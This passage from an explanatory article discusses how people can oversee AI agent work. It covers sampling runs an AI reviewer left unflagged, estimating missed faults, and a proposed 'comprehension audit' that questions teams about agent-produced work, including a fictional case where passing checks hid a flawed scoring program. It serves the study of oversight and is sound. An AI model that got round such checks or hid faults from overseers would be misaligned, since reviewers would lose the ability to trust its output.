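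If the AI reader gives confidence scores, people will find more faults per hour by reading the unflagged runs that scored just below the threshold, but the lower-scoring runs may contain more of the missed faults in total. Suppose 700 of the unflagged runs were near misses and the other 9,000 had very low scores. People read 150 from each group and find nine faults among the near misses and one among the rest. The near misses are nine times as likely to be faulty, but scaling up to the full groups gives an estimated 42 missed faults among the near misses and 60 among the rest.

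The faults that people catch and the AI reader misses are also the best material for correcting it. The team can add some to the AI reader's instructions as examples and keep others aside to test the next version. Dubois and colleagues advise retesting the whole set-up whenever the underlying model changes, because models can interpret the same instructions differently.

### Questioning people instead of reading more

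Bodkin and colleagues propose a different use of scarce human time, called a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it to test whether they understand what they approved. The work may have involved hundreds of agent runs, and the auditor does not try to check every one.

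The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains how the work is designed, what the code does, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. At least one person must be able to answer each important question, but nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work.

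In the researchers' fictional example, a program ranks experiments and automatically passes on the best result. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the team leader says the program leaves it out. A colleague then opens the code and finds that the program fills in each missing score with the median of the completed experiments, so an experiment could win on tests it never finished. The team had reviewed every change, and the automated checks had passed.

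As the example shows, the method is attractive mainly because a follow-up question can expose a gap between what people think the work does and what it actually does, and because the people who answer already know context that an outside reader would need hours to learn. The effort required also depends on how many pieces of work the auditors choose, not directly on how much output the agents produce.

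Some indirect evidence suggests that the problem is real and that audits might help. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI with an unfamiliar programming library ended up understanding it less well. They also cite an experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions.

But a comprehension audit doesn't measure whether the work is sound. In the researchers' other fictional example, an engineer gives a poor justification for discarding an odd result but still passes because they understand what was done. A team could therefore pass every audit and still ship faults that a person reading the runs would have caught.

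Audits also take a lot of time. The researchers estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting the work of giving auditors access. That is about 52 hours per audit, enough for more than 500 six-minute readings. Auditors with the right expertise are scarce, and those who depend on the company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. Teams get short notice of the meeting because they might otherwise study their own work just before it.

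Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. The researchers acknowledge that if the proposed pilot found few gaps, the result would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be bad at spotting confusion. One way to tell would be to include a few people who had studied the documents but not done the work, and see whether the auditors could pick them out.

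An ordinary team could use this idea on a much smaller scale. Before the team relies on a long agent run, someone could ask the person who accepted it what the agent assumed, what it left unfinished and how they know the result is right. These questions would take about as long as a quick reading, and an answer such as "the tests passed" would be a good reason to open the log.
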